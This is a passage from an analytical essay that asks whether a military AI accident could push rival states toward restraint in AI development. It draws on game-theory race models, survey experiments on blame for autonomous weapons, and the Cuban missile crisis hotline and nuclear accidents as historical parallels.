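The resemblance is weaker than it looks. A state deciding what to do next considers only future losses, and a military service that believes it has repaired the recognition software will expect few. The losses also come from using drone swarms, while the prize in Tan's model comes from general AI. The one-sided loss gives a government good reason to change how it uses swarms but little reason to slow its work on general AI.

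The rival's view of the accident could make matters worse. Suppose the rival had given both sides a 0.3 chance of success and now gives the army that had the accident 0.1. The rival's advantage from leading then rises from 20 to 220. If the army agreed that its own chance was 0.1 and its rival's still 0.3, it would prefer by 200 to let the rival lead, but governments seldom conclude that an adversary would develop AI more safely than they would. An accident discourages both sides only if each thinks its own systems could fail in the same way. This is more plausible if the failure came from a general model built by methods that both use, and if investigators could not explain it.

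The invented false warning of a missile attack is closer to nuclear deterrence. Neither state would suffer the disaster if both held back, so D affects their choice, and Tan's own reasoning favours restraint. Washington and Moscow cooperated in such circumstances when they set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

### A model in which restraint can hold

Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which no state deploys. In the example, that outcome is worth 0 to each state, far better than −680, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too.

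*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models whether two countries racing to build AGI would both hold back. They choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misaligned AI, misuse or war. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. A country that keeps the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

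If, again with invented numbers, A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7, which adds 20 to its expected winnings. If c is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. If c is above 20, neither gains by breaking mutual restraint, so restraint is stable. In general, restraint is stable exactly when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the amount that accelerating alone adds to a country's expected winnings. This is less than A − B, the whole advantage of being first.

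In this model a warning shot can matter. An accident that raised both governments' estimate of c from 10 to 50 would make mutual restraint stable, which it was not at 10. Restraint still wouldn't be guaranteed, because mutual acceleration would remain stable too. If its rival is already racing, a country bears c either way, so c cancels out as in Tan's model, and holding back only lowers the country's chance of winning. The two models differ mainly in what each side expects the other to do.

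Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant and the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime, but each country needs a way to detect cheating. They note as a limit of their model that fast development might cause minor accidents, and that a public backlash could then stall progress and shrink the first-mover advantage. If A fell from 100 to 40 in the example, the cost needed for restraint would fall from 20 to 8. A military accident might therefore encourage restraint by making victory less valuable, even if nobody came to fear AI more.

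*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint but fear holding back alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

### Testing the assumptions

Tan's result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which is about competition between companies, acknowledges that arriving late is often better than arriving first, and that a weak first-mover advantage would make firms less likely to cut corners on safety. Military software doesn't seem to be winner-takes-all, since an army with better targeting tools may keep its lead only until an enemy copies them or finds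 a countermeasure. AGI could be different if it accelerated its own improvement, as Tan expects.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control seems about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if its rival raced. If the winner's advantage is only 70 per cent as large, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In an uneven race, pausing can be rational for the leader, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

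Tan's argument would probably be stronger with more players. He leaves that extension to future research, but Roussel and colleagues expect, based on earlier work, that additional competitors would make a pause harder to sustain, because each is another party that might not hold back.

Tan also assumes that once a rival is about to deploy, a state cannot lower the risk by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) drops this assumption and is the strongest reply to his argument. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits, and the risk tends to grow with the gap. The shared loss does not cancel out of the leader's decision, because the leader sets the risk for both firms and can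 reduce it by slowing down.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. At middling levels, racing and holding development to the pace of safety research are both stable. When the risk is high, permanent racing stops being stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't. In one of their numerical examples, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on their measure of risk. An accident that raised both firms' estimate from 0.4 to 0.9 would make restraint possible, and one that raised it above 1 would rule out permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh don't model how firms learn from an accident, and they wrote about companies, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. An accident in which a drone swarm misread an image might not change anyone's estimate of the risk from the most advanced AI.

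The states in Tan's model do not bargain, and he expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs. That is a good objection if the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if restraint is stable, talks only have to convince each side that the other will hold back. Monitoring would help, although Tan warns that it can backfire late in the race, when a state that is behind and sees its rival close to success may rush out an unsafe system.

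Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new model only some time after its developer has built it. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a developer that breaks restraint build a bigger lead before its rivals respond. Military programmes hide their progress for years, and they hide their accidents too. A secret accident cannot change a rival's estimate of the danger, and in these models neither side has good reason to slow down until both have revised their estimates.

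## Survey experiments on accidents and blame in military AI

Restraint in those models depends on people changing their estimate of the danger, and survey experiments can test part of that. Participants read an invented story and answer questions about it. Randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions, so any consistent difference in their answers must come from what changed in the story. Political scientists have used this method to find out whom people blame when an autonomous weapon kills civilians, and how the risk of such mistakes affects support for the weapon.

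### Blame on commanders

*Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* (2022), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of the Peace Research Center Prague, directly tested how a weapon's autonomy affects blame. American participants read about a military strike that killed civilians, in versions that differed in how much the weapon did on its own. The more autonomous the weapon, the less participants approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. But the degree of autonomy didn't change how much they blamed the commanders and operators.

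The use of AI neither reduced nor increased the blame placed on the commanders. A government facing public anger over such a strike could discipline the people who ordered it, and few voters would think it had punished the wrong people. That response would rate at most level 2 on the five-level scale.

People can also blame the machine, and how much they do depends partly on what it is called. In a separate set of experiments on accidents, participants attributed more agency to a machine, and blamed it more, when the researchers called it an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine". Journalists' choice of words might therefore affect how far the public connects an accident with AI. A targeting program that runs on an office computer is less likely to be called a "robot" than a drone is.

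With decision-support software, a person approves each recommendation, so the question is how much blame that person gets. Experiments on public policy decisions suggest that taking advice from an algorithm, rather than from another source, makes no significant difference to how much a decision-maker is blamed. The exceptions were participants who generally trusted elites, who blamed a decision-maker more for rejecting the algorithm's advice, and also for following it if they thought the decision-maker was abdicating responsibility. If the same holds in war, an officer who approved a bad target after a real review might get some sympathy, while one who approved fifty targets in an hour would not. But voters may judge soldiers differently from public policymakers.

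Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied the earlier step, in which a person decides whether to trust the advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, which could be wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

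The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Members of the public wrongly gave way to the AI in 9 per cent of trials where it contradicted them on one of the easier pictures.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap, but they say they can't prove it. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus and worked without the fatigue or fear of a real operation. If training does explain the gap, an army that had an accident through over-reliance could credibly offer training as the remedy, which would have nothing to do with AI in general.

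### A rival's accident

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, ran two survey experiments on US national security experts with Lin-Greenberg (*Algorithms and Influence*, 2022). In one, the experts were less likely to take military action in a crisis when AI, rather than human analysts, had assessed the intelligence. In the other, an accident with a rival's weapon killed American troops, and the experts considered it more deserving of retaliation when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg concluded that national security practitioners forgive AI systems less readily than people who make similar mistakes.

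Here AI did increase blame, but the blame fell on the rival state. Restraint between rivals requires shared alarm, and blaming the other side is a poor basis for it. An expert who thinks the rival was reckless to use the weapon may want to retaliate and still trust American AI. The experts' caution about AI analysis is more encouraging, because in the hypothetical false warning of a missile attack it would give commanders a reason to check the radar before firing.

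### Support for the weapon

Opinion polls usually find that a majority opposes autonomous weapons. A poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of American adults were opposed, and Ipsos later found about 61 per cent opposed across several countries. Horowitz argued in 2016 that such answers depend on context, since opposition weakened substantially when he gave people scenarios in which an autonomous weapon was more militarily useful than the alternatives.

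Carpenter objected that, apart from the baseline, Horowitz had used only scenarios that favoured the weapons. In *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she wrote that he would have protested if she had primed people with stories of weapons slaughtering civilians. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that a question asked without context mixes people's views of autonomy with their views of weapons, and that many people have no settled opinion.

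In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how the risk of accidents affects people's preference between remotely piloted and autonomous drones. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could strike with either type of drone. Participants said which drone they preferred. The five groups of participants differed in what they read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

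| What the group read | Preference for the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the risks | 7 per cent preferred it |
| Both drones carry the same risk | Odds about 2 times those of the group with no comparison |
| The remote-controlled drone is somewhat riskier | Odds about 10 times those of the same-risk group |
| The remote-controlled drone is much riskier | Odds about 1.2 times those of the "somewhat riskier" group, which could be chance |
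| Both carry the same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | No significant difference from the same-risk group |

The odds are the share of people who preferred the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not. Starting from 7 per cent, the ratios imply that roughly 13 per cent preferred it when the risks were equal and about 60 per cent when the piloted drone was somewhat riskier, so a small advantage in accuracy was enough to win over a majority. A promise that officers would be accountable had no measurable effect, although most people in a separate sample of 1,037 thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone.

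The experiment bears on accidents only indirectly. No group read about a past mistake or was told that the autonomous drone was riskier, so Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz's scenarios applies here too. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite psychological research in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake and forgave human errors more easily. An accident would therefore probably reduce support for the weapon that caused it. But the armed service could respond with test results showing that the repaired weapon made fewer mistakes than human pilots, and the experiment suggests many people would accept this.

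An accident might also surprise people less than campaigners expect, because they may already think autonomous weapons often make mistakes. In another sample of 300 Americans, participants who had read the story without any risk figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the piloted one.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, repeated the approach in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

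### Whether an accident changes views of other AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a military AI accident changes what people think about AI outside the military. An accident would need to have this effect to act as a warning shot, because people could turn against autonomous weapons and still be content with AI everywhere else.

The nearest evidence is a survey on the reverse link, from people's general views of AI to their views of military AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country. Across all six uses, the strongest predictor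 of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Jungherr and colleagues infer that people judge military AI largely by what they already think of AI in everyday life.

If they are right, a battlefield accident would probably do little to change opinions about civilian AI, because influence runs mainly from those opinions to opinions about military AI. But a survey taken at a single time cannot establish the direction of influence, and a link between the two sets of opinions is consistent with some influence the other way.

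Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had predicted. These risks included loss of control over people's lives and existential threats to humanity. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. This resembles the saviour premium in Tan's model, in which states that fear a careless rival race harder. An accident that made people more afraid of AI could therefore leave them more willing to see their own army use it.

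A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly give people a report of a strike that killed friendly troops because of an AI system's error, the same report with a human error instead, or no report. They could then ask everyone about compulsory safety tests for commercial AI models, a level 5 measure. Another version could identify the software as a model that civilians also use, which might make the connection to commercial AI easier to see.

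Running the same test on officials would be even more informative, and it is feasible. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national security practitioners about advanced AI. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's chief executive said the 111 respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The survey was part of a project, supported by the Future of Life Institute, whose subjects include loss of control.

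### Polls since the start of the Iran war

Jungherr and colleagues ran their survey in January 2026, shortly before the war with Iran. In mid-March, a few weeks into the war, Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 American adults by telephone. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reported that a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. The question did not mention an accident. Opposition was no higher than in the older polls on autonomous weapons, though the questions were too different for a close comparison.

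General worry about AI did rise. In the same poll, 55 per cent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. But 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, nearly two-thirds expected it to make education worse, and 65 per cent opposed AI data centres in their own community. These concerns could explain the rise without the war.

By September, few Americans seemed to connect the war with AI. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reported a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which only 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war. It also cited a Politico survey in which more than 60 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone. Most people with that fear must have acquired it without hearing much about AI in the war. Jonathan Guyer, a co-author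 of the first poll, thought people would be shocked to learn that intelligence officers use the same AI that people use for homework.

A later poll suggests that Americans were still growing more sceptical of AI in the armed forces. The Reagan Institute conducted the defence survey from 4 to 12 November 2026, and Vlădescu (2026) reported the results in *Jumătate dintre tinerii americani cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA*. Confidence in the military itself was at its lowest since the series began, so some of the scepticism may have been about military leaders rather than AI.

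### What invented scenarios leave out

Survey experiments probably overstate how strongly a military AI accident would affect the public. Every participant reads about the accident and is told its cause as a fact. After a real accident, most people may never hear that AI was involved, and the cause can stay in dispute, as at Minab. Experiments also record answers within minutes, before other news can draw attention away from the accident.

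Governments are even harder to simulate. A minister who withdraws a weapon has to deal with the military service that wanted it, the company that built it and an enemy who may have something similar. Participants choosing between drones face none of these pressures. Even the experts whom Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed answered as individuals, without risking their careers or reading classified briefings. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe how policymakers turn public attitudes into policy.

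Public opinion influences officials to some extent. Researchers have found that politicians change their views on international issues when they see polling data, and Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. Both findings are about foreign policy and the use of force, so they support the idea that an angry public could restrain an army's use of a weapon. They provide much less evidence about whether public anger could lead to rules for AI companies.

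Wargames are somewhat closer to how governments decide, because players argue before they choose. In one wargame set in the Taiwan Strait, a new autonomous weapon in fully automatic mode misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players recommend what the United States should do next. They manage the crisis with China but make no decisions about regulating AI.

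## The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

Surveys and wargames cannot reproduce the fear that President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, felt in October 1962, when they thought a nuclear war might start within hours. Less than eight months later, their governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which became known as the hotline. The crisis began with deliberate decisions rather than an accident, and it did not involve AI. But it is the best-known case of rival states nearly going to war and then agreeing on a remedy, as leaders might after the hypothetical false warning of a missile attack.

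### What went wrong in October 1962

In mid-October, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October, in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

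Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. Officials had to encode, send, decode and translate each message, and one from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process (Maranzani 2013, *In Case of Emergency*). At one point Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio to save time.

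Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy decided not to bomb the missile battery in reply, although his advisers had planned to. The same day, another U-2 lost its way while collecting radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests and flew into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the Americans sent fighters carrying nuclear missiles to protect it. The plane got home safely, but Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

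A direct link might have helped with the stray plane, because Kennedy could have explained the mistake at once. But it could not have saved Anderson, because Khrushchev had not ordered the attack and could not have warned anyone about it.

### Proposals before the crisis

The idea of a direct link was at least four years old by then. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine Parade, who suggested it to American officials in 1958. Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both were interested. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, recommended proposing a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not bring it up there.

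The CIA had already assessed the idea in a secret memorandum, *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961). Its analysts thought a link would be most useful if a missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. The other side would probably believe a warning, because a surprise attack was unlikely to begin with a single weapon and a telephone call.

The CIA analysts were less confident about ambiguous signs of an attack. In an earlier draft, they pointed out that asking Khrushchev whether an attack was under way would be useless, because his word would be no assurance. They suggested that the president could instead tell him that American bombers were taking off as a precaution. Khrushchev could then put his own forces on alert, and neither side would have to strike first in panic.

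The analysts also saw dangers in a direct link. Leaders in a crisis often want to keep their intentions unclear, and the link would let one demand answers the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might call to complain whenever an American reconnaissance plane flew near Soviet territory. China would be suspicious, and so would the leaders of France and West Germany, who did not want the superpowers settling matters without them.

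Before the crisis, both governments had nonetheless formally proposed better communications between heads of government. The United States included them in the draft disarmament treaty it presented in Geneva in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added them to its own draft that July. But these drafts were for general and complete disarmament, which the two sides were far from agreeing on. According to the historical narrative that accompanies the *Memorandum of Understanding* that established the hotline, the Soviet proposals could not be separated from the rest of Moscow's disarmament programme.

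### From the December paper to the June memorandum

On 12 December 1962, the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The text, which the Congressional Record (1963) reprints, warned that "accidents can occur and may be considered deliberate acts", especially during a crisis. The United States proposed several remedies:

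- Each side would give advance notice of large military movements and of unusual numbers of missile launches.
- Observers would watch military traffic at ports, railway junctions and other transport centres.
- Aircraft, mobile teams and overlapping radars would provide further observation.
- Military headquarters would exchange permanent missions.
- Governments would have fast and reliable communications for emergencies.

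The United States offered these proposals as separate measures, so a government could accept one and refuse the rest. The Soviet Union accepted the communications link on 5 April 1963. According to Miller, this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. None of the other proposals became an agreement that year.

The two countries' representatives in Geneva, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June. Its main text is a few sentences long. The two governments agreed to set up a link "for use in time of emergency", keep their own ends working, and deliver messages promptly to their heads of government.

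An annex specified a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow as the main connection, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The link carried typed messages, not speech. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters to print messages in the sender's alphabet. Each government also prepared the coding tapes the other needed to read its messages. Washington delivered its tapes through the Soviet embassy there, and Moscow delivered its tapes through the American embassy. The two governments split the cable rental, and each paid for its own radio messages.

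Rusk had recommended a telephone, but officials chose text because a live conversation could lead to emotional outbursts, mistranslations and hasty decisions. A written message gave leaders time to think about their reply.

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. Schelling had wanted such a link partly so that leaders could stop a war that neither side had intended, but the strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that the hotline would not survive a strategic nuclear exchange.

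### The hotline in the 1967 war

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's exchanges records that a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. Kosygin wanted the fighting to stop and asked the United States to use its influence on Israel. President Lyndon Johnson replied at 8:57, according to the Johnson library's entry for Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967), whereas processing a single message during the 1962 missile crisis had taken half a day.

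Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. One closely fitted the line's original purpose. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading towards it. Without an explanation, Moscow could have thought the United States was joining the war.

But on 10 June, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. CIA analysts had foreseen this kind of pressure six years earlier.

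Simon and Simon found that the Soviet Union didn't use the link in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting. They also consider it a poor channel for negotiation, because leaders who relied on it could act before information from ordinary diplomacy reached them. A direct link speeds up communication, but leaders can use it to threaten as well as to reassure.

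### What the crisis caused and what it sped up

PNND, an international network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, calls the crisis the "final, compelling impetus" for the hotline. This is more accurate than saying the crisis caused it, because Schelling and Gorkin had the idea in 1958 and both governments had formally proposed better communications by July 1962. The crisis probably made the Soviet Union more willing to accept a link without waiting for a general disarmament treaty. The United States also made this easier by offering the link separately.

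The evidence about Soviet motives is thin, since the explanation comes from American officials. Khrushchev also had less reason by 1963 to worry about offending China, because his quarrel with its leaders was already public. The two governments might eventually have agreed on a link without the crisis, but it is hard to believe they would have done so by June 1963, after agreeing on almost nothing about nuclear weapons for years.

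The crisis had a weaker connection to the test ban. On 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, partly because of worldwide fear of radioactive fallout. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Soviet Union had rejected a very similar treaty proposed by the United States and Britain.

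The crisis probably helped to change Khrushchev's mind about a partial test ban. When Kennedy welcomed the end of the confrontation on 28 October, he named a test ban as a priority, and both men wanted an agreement to show that relations could improve. But the two governments spent months failing to agree on a complete ban because they could not settle how many inspections it would need. Khrushchev accepted the partial ban only in July 1963. It needed no inspections because each side could detect tests above ground from a distance. The quarrel with China gave him another reason to seek better relations with the West. The crisis therefore looks like one of several causes of the treaty, and its main effect may have been to bring an agreement forward.

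The treaty still allowed underground tests. The two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and Kennedy won over military leaders and senators partly by promising a vigorous underground programme.

The crisis did not stop nuclear arsenals from growing. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile grew from a little over 3,000 at the time of the crisis to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Humiliation in Cuba may have encouraged the Soviet build-up. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, reportedly told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. But the Soviet Union had planned to build more missiles before the crisis, so the crisis cannot explain the whole increase. Americans had drawn a similarly competitive lesson from Sputnik five years earlier.

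The hotline did not quickly lead to broader agreements, so the spillover effect Kingdon describes was slow and weak here. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum, Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow. In 1984, Schelling was disappointed that it had led to so few further preparations for crises, although the two countries had reached some other agreements on reducing risk since 1971.

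### Submarine B-59

One of the most dangerous incidents of the crisis did not influence any of this. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. On 27 October, American warships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. American officials had sent Moscow an explanation of this signal, but the submarine commanders later said it never reached them.

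B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat inside was extreme. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky calmed down after talking to the ship's political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and brought the submarine to the surface.

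The story became widely known only in 2002, four years after Arkhipov's death, at a Havana conference marking the crisis's fortieth anniversary. In popular versions, three officers voted on whether to fire, and Arkhipov's refusal alone saved the world. Orlov's account is less dramatic, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. Still, it is fairly certain that an exhausted crew with a nuclear weapon and no orders from home had to decide whether a war had begun while explosions went off around them.

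No negotiator in Geneva could use this incident as an argument in 1963. The US Navy had reason to think its tactics had worked, because the submarine had surfaced. The Soviet commanders later said their superiors had rebuked them for letting the Americans find them. Both navies could therefore treat the encounter as a matter of tactics. Sagan found a similar pattern in American nuclear records, where organisations took a near-miss as proof that their safeguards worked.

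The hotline could not have stopped B-59 from firing its nuclear torpedo, since Moscow could not reach the submarine. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had known how close the crew may have come to firing, they might have discussed keeping nuclear weapons off vessels that could lose contact with their commanders. Instead, they fixed the problem they had experienced themselves, the slowness of their messages to each other. A near-miss involving military AI could remain unknown for just as long if the only record of it were a classified log and the memories of a few officers.

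### Why the crisis produced an agreement

Kennedy and Khrushchev had been personally responsible for preventing a war and had seen how little they controlled, so they needed no survey or campaign to convince them of the danger. They could also act themselves, whereas frightened citizens would first have had to persuade a government. The sudden danger affected both leaders, so neither could treat it as the other country's problem.

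The two governments had an inexpensive remedy ready in the hotline. It required some telegraph equipment, a shared rental bill and a few officials to operate it, and neither side had to give up a weapon or admit foreign inspectors. The proposal for observation posts, which would have let foreigners watch military traffic, failed. The partial test ban needed no inspectors and allowed both sides to go on testing underground. These cases suggest that the crisis made the two governments willing to accept measures that required few concessions, but did much less to make them accept more demanding ones.

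They also shared an interest in avoiding an accidental war, which would have ruined both. Unlike the states in Tan's model, both could avoid the disaster by showing restraint.

The hotline was a very narrow agreement between rival states, which made it a level 4 response on the five-level scale. It covered emergency communication and did not limit nuclear weapons. The test ban was also level 4, but it came closer to the nuclear equivalent of level 5 because it restricted one method of developing new weapons, whatever the reason for developing them. The crisis deserves less credit for the test ban than for the hotline.

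The closest AI equivalent of the hotline would be a channel for governments to tell each other that a military system had malfunctioned and that they were not attacking. It might prevent a war, and leaders could probably agree on it after a bad enough scare, but it would not require anyone to test commercial models or slow their development.

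## Accidents and false alarms between nuclear powers

The missile crisis frightened the leaders themselves, but many other dangerous moments with nuclear weapons have been smaller and less public. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed, warning computers reported attacks that nobody had launched, and a military exercise on one side alarmed the other. None of these events involved AI, though in several of them software gave people false information. It helps to compare them by what happened, who knew at the time, how officials explained it, and what changed afterwards.

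### A crash in North Carolina

In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers, a B-52, broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

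When the aircraft broke up in the 1961 Goldsboro accident, safety pins that the crew was meant to remove by hand were pulled out. One bomb then went through almost the whole sequence of a real attack. Its generator supplied power, its parachute opened, its timers ran, and it sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. A switch still set to "safe" stopped the signal. This type of switch was not very reliable. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal film in which engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, mention some thirty incidents where it had operated by accident. The second bomb fell without a parachute. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) explains that the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts.

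The public knew about the crash but not how close the bomb had come to exploding. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told a private meeting in January 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. He was arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without the president's approval. A Sandia safety supervisor, Parker Jones, reached a similar conclusion in a secret memo, which the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained and the Guardian published in 2013. Even after publication, Wellerstein found, many people online assumed the fears were exaggerated, and some confused the bomb with one lost off Georgia in 1958.

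The engineers could conclude either that the bomb had worked as its designers intended, since it did not explode, or that every safeguard except one had failed. The Sandia investigators recommended speeding up a modification, already under way, to remove the cords that had pulled out the pins. The flights continued. This was a level 1 response on the five-level scale, meaning repair of the system.

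Two years before the crash, a Sandia study listed the possible consequences of an accidental nuclear explosion, including that somebody might mistake it for the start of a war and that public and diplomatic reactions might lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". People responsible for making the weapons safe therefore counted a strong public response among the dangers of an accident. Officials who thought this way had a motive to say as little as possible about accidents.

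### Crashes in Spain and Greenland

On 17 January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over the Spanish coast, and seven airmen died. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. One landed nearly intact and one sank in the Mediterranean. The conventional explosives in the other two went off and scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned of this kind of contamination in 1958, when the armed forces were introducing bombs with the nuclear material already sealed inside.

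American officials were reluctant at first to admit a bomb was missing, but they could not hide a naval search that lasted almost three months. The American ambassador swam in the sea in front of reporters to show that the water was safe. Spain banned American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace, and the United States reduced the number of alert flights.

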